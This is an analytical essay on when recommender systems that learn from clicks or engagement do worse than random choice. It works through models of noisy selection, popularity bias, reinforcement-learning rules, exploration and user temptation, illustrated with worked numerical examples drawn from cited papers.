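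The guarantee also applies only to the comparison with a random draw from the same pool. A noisy test can easily lead to a choice that is worse than the current one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example in which a single candidate is worse than the current choice by an amount e, and the test's error has a standard deviation of e. The candidate looks better in about one test in six, and a rule that accepts it whenever it looks better loses e each time, even though the test has no bias.

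Finally, the errors have to follow the same distribution for every item. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that when they do not, picking the highest observed value can be arbitrarily many times worse than the best rule, even if every error averages zero. It can also be worse than random choice. Suppose a pool has one well-tested article with a v of 1 and no measurement error, and four new articles with a v of 0, each measured with an error of +2 or −2 with equal probability. The old article gets the highest score only if all four errors are negative, which happens one time in sixteen. Picking the highest score therefore gives an average v of 0.06, against 0.20 for random choice.

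When some items have been shown far less often than others, their observed click rates fluctuate more, so choosing the item with the highest rate can favour them. This does harm if the rarely shown items are also worse on average. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* addresses the problem by adjusting each item's score by an offset that depends on the item's error distribution.

A recommender does worse than random choice in expectation only if it has a systematic error that favours less satisfying items, as happens with clickbait. This can happen even if the error is no larger on average for the worse items. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the true goal, but extreme errors are more likely at some levels than others. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls without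 limit as selection on the score becomes stricter.

Favouring clicked items can also do worse than random choice in a single pool by chance, for example if a dull article has an appealing title. Over many pools these chance effects cancel out, unless dull articles get appealing titles more often than good ones do.

### A measured case

In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) found that ranking music by popularity did slightly worse than random choice in an experiment. They recruited about 1,000 people online and asked each to play about 100 tracks, chosen at random from a set of about 1,000. Participants reported whether they liked each track and whether they had heard it before. Because the tracks were assigned at random, the answers gave an unbiased estimate of how many people liked each one.

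The researchers then gave a recommender only the answers about tracks that participants already knew. This resembles ordinary platform data, which covers only items that have reached people. The recommender ranked tracks by number of likes. When the researchers tested the ranking on known tracks, as a standard evaluation would, it appeared to perform well. When they used all the answers, slightly fewer people liked the top-ranked track than liked a random one, and the difference was statistically significant.

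They also shuffled the data so that how well known a track was had no relation to how many people liked it. Recommending popular tracks still looked much more effective than it was, but it now beat random choice. As one would expect from the noise argument, unrelated differences in exposure made the ranking less accurate, but it did worse than random choice only with the real pattern of exposure.

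The result concerns likes, not clicks, and the shortfall was small. It comes from one set of tracks and one group of paid participants. Still, it compares ranking by likes directly with random choice, using data suited to that comparison, and the paper's theoretical analysis explains why other data could give a different answer. If the chance that someone rates an item depends only on whether they like it, ranking by likes is the best possible way to rank items in the same order for everyone. If that chance is unrelated to liking and varies much more between items than liking does, the ranking is close to random. If liking and other factors both affect the chance, any outcome is possible, including a ranking worse than random.

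### Satisfaction per showing or per click

The comparisons so far measure satisfaction per showing, and measuring it per click can reverse them. Suppose a pool contains a quiz with a click rate of 0.9 and a satisfaction per click of 0.5, and an essay with a click rate of 0.3 and a satisfaction per click of 1.

| Policy | Clicks per showing | Satisfaction per showing | Satisfaction per click |
|---|---|---|---|
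| Uniform random | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Click-maximising | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The click-maximising policy shows only the quiz, which gives more satisfaction per showing than random choice but less per click. Random choice gives 0.625 per click, which is total satisfaction divided by total clicks (0.375/0.6). This is lower than 0.75, the plain average of 0.5 and 1, because three-quarters of the clicks go to the quiz.

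The right measure depends on what limits the user. Someone who sees 100 recommendations a day and clicks on whatever appeals gains 45 units from the click-maximising policy and 37.5 from random choice. Someone who opens only ten items a day gains 5 units from the click-maximising policy and 6.25 from random choice.

Satisfaction per click also falls below its level under random choice more easily than satisfaction per showing does. Under random choice, an item's share of all clicks is proportional to c. Under the click-proportional policy, it is proportional to c². The same algebra as before shows that the click-proportional policy changes satisfaction per click by Cov(c, s) / mean(c), where the covariance and mean are weighted by each item's share of clicks under random choice. For the quiz and the essay, this is −0.056/0.75 = −0.075, which lowers satisfaction per click from 0.625 to 0.55.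 The change is negative whenever items with higher click rates tend to give less satisfaction per click. Satisfaction per showing falls only when this tendency is strong enough to outweigh the extra clicks.

The two measures disagree partly because clicks take time. If the user could have spent that time on something worth k, the net gain from a click is s − k. When k is 0.25, the quiz and the essay have the same net gain per showing (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225). When k is higher, the click-maximising policy does worse per showing as well. A satisfaction scale with its zero at the point of indifference already accounts for k. On such a scale, satisfaction per showing is the right measure for a user who sees a fixed number of recommendations.

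Cañamares and Castells also compare the number of people who like a track with the share of its raters who like it. The number depends partly on how many people have come across the track, an influence that the share largely removes. In the data on known tracks, ranking by share did better than ranking by number when the researchers used all the answers, but worse in the standard evaluation. The share needs a statistical correction for tracks with few ratings, since a track with two ratings can easily have two likes by chance.

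### When users differ

If users differ, the covariance and top-item conditions apply to each user with that user's own values of c and v. A personalised recommender can therefore do better than random choice for some users and worse for others, and its overall result is the average across users.

Recommenders often combine the clicks of many users. The popularity recommender in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) is the extreme case, because it counts every user's interactions with each item and gives everyone the same recommendations. Pooling clicks this way gives more influence to people who click a lot. In the following made-up example, a quarter of users are frequent clickers.

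| Group | Item A: c | Item A: v | Item B: c | Item B: v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent clickers (25%) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Other users (75%) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Within each group, the item with more clicks is also the more satisfying one, but pooling clicks across the groups still does worse than random choice. The pooled click rate is 0.24 for A and 0.18 for B, so a recommender that maximises pooled clicks shows A to everyone and scores 0.175 per showing. Random choice scores 0.30, and a recommender that maximised clicks separately for each group would score 0.475.

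Personalisation can also make a recommender do worse than random choice. Suppose three users each find a different kind of story hard to resist, but none of them gains anything from any of the three kinds. Each user clicks on their own kind 60% of the time and on the other two kinds 5% of the time. All three click on a useful explainer 30% of the time and gain 1 unit from each click. Averaged over the users, each kind of story has a click rate of 23%, so a recommender that pools clicks shows the explainer, and users gain an average of 0.30 units per showing. A personalised recommender that maximises clicks shows each user the kind they find hard to resist, and they gain nothing. Random choice among the four items gives an average gain of 0.075 units.

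Cañamares and Castells tested two versions of a personalised method that recommends what similar users liked. One version added up likes and the other averaged them. Adding looked better in the standard evaluation, but averaging did better when the researchers used all the answers, so personalisation had not removed the distortion from the data.

An operator who checks clicks against survey answers can also miss a harmful policy because users differ. People who enjoy a service more may click more on everything, which produces a positive correlation between clicks and satisfaction across all users. In the same data, the correlation can be negative for every individual user, if each person clicks most on the items that satisfy them least. To find out whether clicks help to choose items, the operator has to compare different items shown to the same user.

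## Does it matter how the recommender learns?

In the comparisons so far, the recommender had exact click rates. A real recommender starts without them and learns them by showing items. Its policy on a given day depends on how fast it learns and which items it has shown. Two recommenders with the same items and users can therefore differ enough that one does better than random choice and the other does worse.

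### The Roth–Erev rule

The simplest click-reinforcing rule gives each item a weight. The recommender shows each item with probability proportional to its weight, and adds one to the weight each time a user clicks the item. If the three items on the news page start with a weight of 1 each and the first user clicks the teaser, the weights become 1, 1 and 2, and the teaser's probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The rule is named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, who used it to model how people learn in games. Skyrms (2014), in *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error*, describes it as an urn of coloured balls. The learner draws a ball at random, takes the action that matches its colour, puts the ball back and adds a number of balls of that colour equal to the action's reward.

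Under this rule, the recommender shows item i with probability wᵢ/W, where wᵢ is the item's weight and W is the sum of all the weights. A user then clicks it with probability cᵢ, so one showing adds wᵢcᵢ/W to the item's weight on average, which is a fraction cᵢ/W of that weight. The factor 1/W is the same for every item, so we can measure time for all of them by η, the sum of 1/W over all showings so far. If each weight follows its average growth, it grows exponentially in η at a rate equal to the item's click rate, and weights that start out equal become proportional to exp(ηcᵢ).

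These are the exponential policies from the previous section. On average, the Roth–Erev rule starts at uniform random choice and moves through these policies towards the click-maximising one. The probabilities follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which options that do better than the current average become more likely. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) derives this equation for a continuous-time version of the rule, with an extra factor that affects only the speed.

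That factor matters because W grows with every click, so η advances more slowly as clicks accumulate. After the recommender has collected 1,000 clicks, each further showing advances η by less than 0.001.

### Where the rule ends up, and how long it takes

As Skyrms reports, Alan Beggs proved in 2005 that the Roth–Erev rule converges with probability one to the option that pays best. *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors* (Sariev, Fortini and Petrone, 2021) extends results of this kind to an unlimited number of options. For a recommender that learns from clicks, the option that pays best is the item with the highest click rate. The theorems therefore guarantee that the rule will eventually show that item almost all the time, whether or not it satisfies users.

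Statisticians who run clinical trials care about the speed of convergence because a trial that works like this urn gives more and more of its patients the treatment that succeeds most often. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2008) calculates this speed for any number of treatments. For the recommender, the weight of an item with click rate c grows roughly as t^(c/c_max), where t is the number of showings and c_max is the highest click rate in the pool.

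The lesser item's share of showings shrinks very slowly when click rates are close. Suppose the two highest click rates are 0.4 and 0.5. The lesser item's weight grows as t^0.8 and the leader's as t, so the lesser item's share shrinks as t^(−0.2). A tenfold drop therefore takes 10⁵ times as many showings. If the lesser item still gets 20% of showings after the first 10,000, it will get about 2% after a billion.

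Zhang and colleagues show that when several items tie for the highest click rate, their shares settle at random values that depend on early luck. With two tied items and starting weights of 1, the first item's final share is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. Larger starting weights reduce the effect of luck. If both weights start at 100, the final share will usually be between 43% and 57%. Each item's expected share is 50% either way, so over many runs the recommender does as well on average as a random draw from the tied items, even though a single run can strongly favour the worse one.

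Because the rule learns slowly, user satisfaction can stay far from its final level for a long time. In the first of the two five-item pools from the previous section, moderate selection on clicks helped and strong selection did harm. With a starting weight of 100 for each item in that pool, satisfaction per showing on the average path peaks after about 2,500 showings and falls back to the level of random choice after about 12,000. The average over all showings since the start stays above random choice until about 26,000. After five million showings, satisfaction per showing is 2.77, against 4.2 for random choice. If an operator trained this recommender on 5,000 showings and then froze it, users would remain better off than with random choice indefinitely. In the second pool, the same rule does worse than random choice for its first 12,000 showings and better after that.

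A rule with a constant step size moves much faster. The news page uses such a rule, which moves a clicked item's probability a tenth of the way towards 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin's theorem that these rules also follow the replicator equation when the steps are very small. Here η increases by the same step size at every showing. For the items with click rates of 0.4 and 0.5, a step of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the item with the higher click rate by ten in about 230 showings on the average path.

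The speed comes with a risk that the Roth–Erev rule avoids. Oyarzun and Ruf (2012), in *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates*, show that a constant-step rule has a positive probability of choosing the worse option at every turn forever. An early run of successes can push the other option's probability towards zero so fast that the learner never tries it again. For two items with click rates of 0.4 and 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the chance of settling on the item with the lower click rate is, by a standard approximation, about one in ten with steps of 0.1 and below one in a billion with steps of 0.01. Oyarzun and Ruf prove that steps that shrink over time, as in the Roth–Erev rule, can eliminate the risk.

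Some learning rules never settle on one option. Skyrms analyses one called probe-and-adjust, in which the learner usually repeats its last choice but occasionally tries the alternative. It then keeps whichever gave the larger reward, tossing a coin if the rewards were equal. With two options that give a reward 90% and 50% of the time, in the long run it chooses the better one 70% of the time. A recommender that learned this way would keep a mild preference for clicked items however long it ran. In a two-item pool with those click rates, where the more-clicked item is clickbait, it would do worse than random choice, but by less than half as much as a recommender that showed only the clickbait.

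### When the feedback is the true reward

A Roth–Erev-type rule does improve what users get if the feedback it learns from is what they want. McCamish, Termehchy and Ghadakchi prove this in *A Signaling Game Approach to Data Querying and Interaction* (2018) for a database that learns to interpret vague queries. In their example, someone who types "MSU" may want Michigan State University, but the database also contains Missouri State, Mississippi State and Murray State. The system keeps a separate set of weights for each query, picks an interpretation with probability proportional to its weight, and adds the user's reward to the weight of the interpretation it used.

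The theorem states that the expected quality of the answers never falls from one interaction to the next, apart from small errors that add up to a finite total. The main step of the proof writes the expected improvement for a query as

(variance of the reward across interpretations) / (total weight for that query),

where the variance counts each interpretation in proportion to how often the system currently returns it. A variance can't be negative, so the expected quality doesn't fall.

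The expression is a variance because the system updates its weights using the same reward we use to measure the quality of the answer. If the system updates its weights using clicks but we measure quality by satisfaction, the expression becomes the covariance from the previous section, which can be negative, so the proof fails at that step. McCamish and colleagues stress that their result holds for any measure of reward, which is true as long as the system learns from the same measure we use to judge it.

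The analysis leaves out noisy feedback, such as mistaken clicks. The proof would still hold if mistakes were equally common for every result, but it can fail when misleading titles cause systematic errors.

The result also doesn't show how good the final answers will be. *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error* describes simulations of a related game, in which a sender and a receiver develop a shared code by Roth–Erev learning. After a million rounds, 9.6% of runs with three situations had settled on a code that confused some of them, compared with 59.4% of runs with eight situations. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* proves that in such games the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but that many different final codes are possible. The difficulty arises because both sides are learning. Users of the database learn too. McCamish and colleagues found in a Yahoo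 search log that people revise how they phrase their queries, and that over longer periods the Roth–Erev rule predicted their choices best of the models tested.

### Items that users never see

An item that the recommender doesn't show can't get clicks, and a rule that relies on past clicks may never show it again, a problem called lock-in. Suppose a recommender shows two items once each and from then on always shows the one with the higher observed click rate. Their true click rates are 0.5 and 0.4. One time in five, the user ignores the first item and clicks the second. The first item's observed rate is then zero, while the second's can fall but never reach zero, so the recommender never shows the first item again and never collects the data that could show it is better.

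McCamish and colleagues describe the same problem in database search. Most such systems rank results by a fixed score and show only the top few, so users give feedback only on results that the initial score favoured. The usual remedy is exploration, deliberately showing items of uncertain value to learn about them. The Roth–Erev rule explores without an added mechanism because its weights never fall, so every item keeps appearing, though less and less often.

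Lock-in always leaves users less satisfied than the best policy would. When early luck is unrelated to satisfaction, though, lock-in does as well on average as random choice, because the item it settles on is effectively a random draw from the pool. Outcomes vary more than under random choice, since users get the same item every time and it may be very good or very bad. If the initial ranking already favours less satisfying items, lock-in preserves that bias.

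*How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that includes the neutral case. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At each step, a user picks an item by popularity rank with probability β, and otherwise picks one with probability proportional to its quality. The parameter α sets how strongly the popularity-based picks concentrate on the top of the ranking.

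The average quality of the chosen items is 2/3 when all picks follow quality. If all picks follow popularity instead, early luck decides the ranking and the average is 1/2, the same as for a uniform random draw. In simulations with a million picks per run, average quality was highest when α was 1 and about 40% of picks followed popularity, because a moderate amount of copying strengthens the signal from users who judge for themselves. When α was larger, the items that were ahead early on stayed ahead, and average quality was lower.

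The model defines quality as the probability that a user picks the item without knowing how popular it is, so it contains no clickbait, and popularity can only weaken a signal that favours better items. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) also finds a harmful and a benign regime. In its model, users can recognise the best item within a small random selection, and careful use of popularity, together with a little effort from users, brings the rankings by quality and popularity into perfect agreement.

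### What exploration can't fix

Exploration improves a recommender's estimates of click rates, which brings it closer to the policy that maximises clicks. If the most-clicked item is clickbait, a recommender that explores well will find it sooner and more reliably than one that gets stuck recommending something else.

When a recommender does worse than random choice, reserving a fixed share of showings for random picks narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If a tenth of showings are random, satisfaction per showing moves a tenth of the way from its previous level to that of random choice.

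Users' behaviour can also defeat exploration. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) considers users who are drawn to items because other people chose them. It shows that one can't in general use users' choices to tell popularity and quality apart, since two pools of items with different qualities can produce identical behaviour once the effect of popularity has reached its maximum. So for any ranking algorithm, there is some pool where users keep losing a fixed amount per choice, however much data the algorithm gathers. The paper finds an efficient exploration method only by assuming that popularity and quality vary enough to be separated.

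Ratings have a similar problem. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) models users who combine the platform's score for each item with private knowledge of their own tastes, such as a traveller's wish to stay near the waterfront. A highly ranked hotel attracts many people who don't especially want its location, while a low-ranked one attracts only people who do. The low-ranked hotel therefore gets inflated ratings from its few guests, and the average ratings understate how good the top hotel is. Schmit and Riquelme prove that under some conditions this bias misleads a constant fraction of users forever, even if the platform uses a standard method for balancing exploration against immediate results.

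The paper shows that if the ratings were free of this bias, the platform would hardly need to explore, because users with varied tastes would try enough different items on their own. Asking people how an item compared with what they expected might remove the bias, but as the paper points out, a platform that records only behaviour can't do this.

### Repeated retraining

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* simulates a platform that keeps retraining its recommender on behaviour the recommender has influenced. The paper calls this algorithmic confounding, because the data mix what users like with what the system showed them. Each simulated community has 100 users, who choose one item per round based on its position in the list and what they know of its value to them. The simulations compare four common types of recommender with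 one that recommends at random and an ideal one that knows every user's true utility.

After a single round of training, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level found under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders retrained every round, all but the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Recommending by popularity made the whole population's choices most alike. Users who got less utility tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to correct for the system's influence raised utility and reduced the convergence.

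The "decreases utility" in the paper's title is relative to the ideal recommender, and the published utility comparisons don't establish that any of the four trained systems did worse than the random one. The simulated users knew about 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so misleading item titles could have almost no effect. The losses come from recommending too narrow a range of items to people with different tastes. The paper also notes that if a program doesn't break ties between equally scored items at random, the random recommender gets an unfair advantage in early rounds because it exposes users to more variety.

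### Mixing popular and niche items

Besbes and colleagues study a recommender that fails to explore because exploring reduces clicks. In their model, the platform recommends two items in each period, and each item is either popular or niche. Popular items have the same base value for everyone. Niche items have a base value of (1 − p)/p for a small fraction p of users and −1 for the rest, so their average over all users is zero. If p is 1%, for example, a niche item is worth 99 to each of its fans. The user sees both items, adds a random element to the value of each, and takes the better one or neither. Engagement is the probability that the user takes something.

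The paper proves that when p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. The platform would have to show niche items to many people who don't want them to find each fan, and a fan adds no more to engagement than anyone else who takes an item. Users in this model never regret a choice. The loss arises because a click records that a user preferred an item to the alternatives, but not by how much.

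The alternative policy first shows one niche item and one popular item. If the user takes the niche item, the platform keeps showing a mixed pair, and otherwise it soon switches to two popular items. The platform doesn't need to measure utility because the two groups behave so differently. When p is very small and popular items have a base value of 1, fans almost always take the niche item, while other users take it only 9% of the time and so see the mixed pair for only about 1.1 periods on average.

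The test reduces engagement only slightly because the second slot still holds a popular item. A non-fan who sees the mixed pair takes something 76% of the time, compared with 84% for two popular items. If the platform had only one slot, showing the same user a niche item would reduce engagement from 73% to 27%. If the platform values each period 90% as much as the one before, the exploring policy lowers engagement by 1.2% and raises utility by 51%. As the platform puts more weight on the future, the engagement loss approaches zero and the utility gain approaches 54%.

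Besbes and colleagues don't include a random policy, but their formulas give its value. The table shows averages per period for very small p and popular items with a base value of 1. "Random" means each slot is equally likely to hold either type.

| Policy | Engagement | Utility, all users | Utility, non-fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 0.84 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Random | 0.69 | 2.06 | 1.31 |
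| One item of each type | 0.76 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| Mixed first, then tailored (long run) | 0.84 | 2.86 | 1.86 |

Maximising engagement does about 10% worse than random choice here, because a few people gain an enormous amount from a random pair of items. Everyone else, which is nearly the whole population, does much better with two popular items. Maximising engagement does better than random choice overall once the popular items' base value exceeds about 1.7.

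The paper relaxes some of its assumptions in numerical tests, where the platform no longer knows how much users value either type and the value of niche items follows a smoother distribution. A simple policy shows the mixture for a fixed number of periods, then commits to the type the user chose more often. This policy again reduced engagement very little, and it greatly increased utility when the value of niche items was concentrated in few enough users.

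All these gains depend on users choosing the item that is best for them. If the second slot held the celebrity teaser instead of a niche item, many users would click it, and the same policy would classify them as fans and keep showing it to them.

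## What if users give in to temptation or adapt to the recommender?

The comparisons so far treated each click as a separate event with a fixed value. On a feed, one click leads to the next, and people often keep clicking after they have had enough. They may also change what they click once they notice how the recommender responds, and their tastes can shift with what they see. Any of these can bring the performance of a recommender that learns from clicks closer to that of random choice or push it further below.

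### Two systems in one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the user of a feed to a party guest sitting by a bowl of potato chips. The guest may eat nearly all of them while hoping the host will take the bowl away, but a host who judged only by how much the guest ate would refill it.

Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is deliberate and looks ahead, and the model measures the user's utility by its judgement. Three numbers describe the content:

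- Moreishness (m) is the probability that an item appeals to System 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items give it nothing.
- Value (b) is the average benefit to System 2 of an item it still wants.

Each item also takes up time that would be worth 1 unit elsewhere. A session then has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item yields a net gain of b − 1. In the second, the user would rather leave but can do so only after an item that doesn't appeal to System 1. This phase lasts m/(1 − m) items on average, and each one costs 1 unit. Adding the phases gives

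session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

utility = (b − 1)/(1 − q) − m/(1 − m).

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The platform sees only the session length. Suppose b is 2, the span q is 0.8 and the moreishness m is 0, so that sessions last 5 items and give 5 units of utility. Raising the span to 0.9 doubles the session length to 10 items and the utility to 10. Raising the moreishness to 5/6 instead also doubles the session length, but utility falls to zero. If the platform tested both changes, it would record them as equally successful.

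### A more engaging feed that does worse than random choice

Suppose a platform has two sources of content, documentaries and short clips. Both have a value of 2 and a span of 0.8, but the documentaries have a moreishness of 0 and the clips 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a feed that picks each item's source at random behaves like a single source with their average parameters, so an even mixture has a moreishness of 0.4.

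| Feed | Moreishness | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Random mixture | 0.4 | 5.67 | 4.33 |
| Clips only | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

A platform that maximised session length would show only clips, and its users would get less than a quarter of the utility they would get from a random mixture. The paper's theorems compare the most engaging content with the most useful. They don't include this example or the comparison with random choice, but the figures follow from the paper's formulas.

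The mixture also does better than the average of the two pure feeds, which is 3, because unwanted viewing grows faster and faster as moreishness rises and the documentaries keep interrupting runs of clips. Whenever sources differ only in moreishness and people still visit, the most engaging source does worse than a random mixture. If sources differ only in span, the most engaging source does better. For example, with no moreishness, a value of 2 and spans of 0.8 and 0.9, the more engaging source gives 10 units of utility and the random mixture gives 6.67.

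Content that appeals to System 1 may also be better. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case in which value rises with moreishness (m). If value is 2 + m and the span is still 0.8, utility rises until m is about 0.55, where it reaches 6.5, then falls to zero when m is about 0.91. Session length grows over the whole range, so it is a good guide to utility only until m is about 0.55. Choosing items at random from the full range of m, 0 to 1, gives an average m of 0.5 and a utility of 6.5, which is close to the best possible.

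The paper suggests using surveys to tell these cases apart. In the documentary feed, each further item adds a unit of utility, so people who stay longer are better off. In the clips feed, users end up 1 unit better off on average whether a session has 3 items or 30, because the longer session contains more items they wanted and more they didn't. An operator who found no relation between session length and satisfaction would have reason to distrust session length as a target. If moreishness is higher than span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer.

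### What the user would otherwise be doing

*Recommendation and Temptation* models which item people choose rather than how long they stay, and it includes alternatives outside the platform. Each option has some enrichment, which is what the user wants on reflection, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two. In the paper's simulations, the weight on enrichment is typically about 0.25.

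The paper illustrates the role of alternatives with a gambler and a student who should be revising for an exam. The table uses invented numbers for these cases. Gambling has an enrichment of −4 and a temptation of 7, which gives it a score of 4.25. Revision has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 2, which gives it a score of 4. The platform recommends one item, and the user takes it only if it scores higher than the alternative. The last two columns show the enrichment the user ends up with.

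| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Score | Gambler gets | Student gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | −4 (gambles) | 10 (revises) |
| Science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The paper's click-based recommender ranks items by score, so it shows the cat video to both people. The gambler gets 1, which is better than the 0.67 that a random item gives on average. The student also gets 1, but a random item would give 5.33 on average. The items and the recommender are the same in both cases, so whether the recommender does better or worse than random choice depends only on the alternative.

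Random choice also loses its advantage when the platform shows a list, because the user picks the most tempting item on it. If the student sees two random items instead of one, the average falls from 5.33 to 2.33. If the student sees all three, they always watch the cat video. An extra recommendation does no harm without temptation, because people can ignore it, but *Recommendation and Temptation* points out that with temptation, one extra item can make the outcome arbitrarily worse.

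The paper's simulations, which follow 1,000 users and 250 items for 50 rounds, show the same dependence on alternatives. When the alternatives were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, click-based recommendations did better than recommendations based on ratings or on enrichment alone, because they kept users away from those alternatives. When the alternatives were more enriching, click-based recommendations drew users away from them.

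The paper's own method did best in every scenario. It recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user turns it down for something else. It was compared with four other methods, none of which was random choice. Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. The test therefore doesn't show how real people would respond.

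### Clicking less, or leaving

The simplest response to a disappointing item is to stop clicking on others like it. On the three-item news page, the celebrity teaser had a click rate of 0.40. If readers' experience brings that rate below 0.20, the match report becomes the most-clicked item. The click-maximising policy, which previously did worse than random choice, then earns 0.60 per showing, against about 0.50 for random choice. The click-proportional policy matches random choice only when the teaser's click rate falls to about 0.13.

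This correction depends on readers recognising a teaser before they click it. If a publisher changes its headline style, readers have to learn to recognise its teasers again.

Users can also leave altogether. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions get longer as the platform raises moreishness, until users quit "cold turkey". Sessions are longest just before that point, where users gain nothing from visiting. Being able to leave therefore protects users from a loss, but it doesn't get them the 4.33 that a random mixture gave in the example. If the pool is so bad that a random mixture would also drive users away, random choice gives them zero as well.

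Even this protection works only if users can predict how a visit will go. If the documentaries and clips were replaced by a feed with a moreishness of 0.85, users would lose an average of 0.67 units per visit. People who expected to stop in time would keep coming back despite these losses.

A user can ration clicks instead of always clicking or leaving. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, study people who enjoy the content but don't want it to change their opinions. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. Each click moves it towards the recommended item, and when the user stops clicking, it drifts back towards where it began. The user's utility is a weighted combination of the benefit from clicking and a penalty for how far their opinion has moved.

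The paper compares three user policies over repeated blocks of time. A fixed user clicks on the same number of recommendations in every block. A decreasing user clicks less in each block and eventually stops. An adaptive user cuts back only when their opinion has moved, by the end of a block, further than they will tolerate.

Suppose a user starts at −1 on a political issue and keeps getting articles at +1. With the paper's experimental settings and a benefit of 1 per click, a user who always clicks ends up at 0.375, mildly in favour of what they first opposed, with a utility of −0.19. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to −1 and has a utility of 0. An adaptive user who cuts back from eight clicks per block to four stays close to −1 and has a utility of 0.22.

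Mollabagher and Naghizadeh don't test random recommendations as a separate policy, but their equations give the result. If each article's position is a uniform random number from −1 to 1, the user who always clicks gets 0.16 and the adaptive user gets 0.24. Adapting removes most of the gap between the one-sided feed and random choice, but random choice is still slightly better.

The one-sided feed is close to a worst case. A platform that learned to recommend articles near the user's own view would cause little drift and do better than random choice by this measure. The model also measures drift only at the end of each block. In the example, the adaptive user's opinion swings from near −1 to about 0.37 and back within every block of eight recommendations, which seems unrealistic for political opinions.

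### Clicking to teach the recommender

Some users turn down an item they would enjoy because they don't want to see more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile.

The model has two kinds of item. Tempting items hold everyone's attention for longer, but some users gain more from the other kind, which we can call rewarding items. The remaining users gain more from tempting items. A user's System 2 determines whether they engage with an item, and their System 1 determines for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement time. It has accurate information about how each type of user behaves, and it infers a user's type from the items they accept and refuse.

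If enough of the expected engagement comes from users who hold out for rewarding items, the algorithm offers those by default. Otherwise, such a user has to refuse a tempting item to show what type they are. Suppose a tempting item gives the user a reward of A and a rewarding item gives B, and the user values each future step at a fraction γ of the one before. Accepting tempting items forever is worth A/(1 − γ). Refusing the first one and getting rewarding items from then on is worth γB/(1 − γ). Refusing is better when γ is greater than A/B, which we can write as

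1/(1 − γ) > B/(B − A).

The left side is the user's effective horizon, roughly the number of future recommendations they consider. If B is 10 and A is 8, the horizon has to be longer than 5 recommendations. If A is 9.5, it has to be longer than 20, and if A is 2, a horizon of just over 1 is enough. People can easily steer away from items that are nearly worthless to them. It is harder when the items are almost as good as what they want, because refusing one gives up a lot of immediate value for a small improvement in later recommendations.

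When B is 10 and A is 8, choosing randomly between the two kinds gives an average of 9. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept every tempting item and get 8, which is worse than random. Users who refuse the first item get nothing for it and 10 for each later one, so their average passes 9 after ten recommendations. Strategic clicking can therefore beat random choice, but only for patient users in fairly long sessions.

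Shirali also considers a button that takes a little effort to press and only signals disinterest. It lets users show their type while still engaging with some of the tempting items. The signal is informative because people who like the tempting items have no reason to make the effort. If tempting items hold attention twice as long as rewarding ones and pressing the button takes almost no effort, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 recommendations to 3.

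These horizons are probably too short for real feeds. In the model, one refusal is enough to show that a user doesn't prefer tempting items, because everyone who does always accepts them. On a real page, a missing click is more ambiguous. Shirali also assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of item will be, but misleading titles are designed to keep them from knowing.

### When tastes change

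Repeated exposure can make people like something more and then tire of it. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the marketing researcher Samsun Knight describes a model he published in 2026 in which enjoyment of a style follows an inverted U, rising as the style becomes familiar and falling once the listener has heard too much of it.

Knight identifies two ways a recommender can go wrong under these conditions. One is to be short-sighted, dropping an unfamiliar style after a few weeks of testing when people need years to develop a taste for it. His example is hip-hop, which began at block parties in the 1970s Bronx and took about two decades to become the best-selling music in the United States. A recommender that tested it on disco listeners in 1978 would have recorded little engagement and stopped promoting it.

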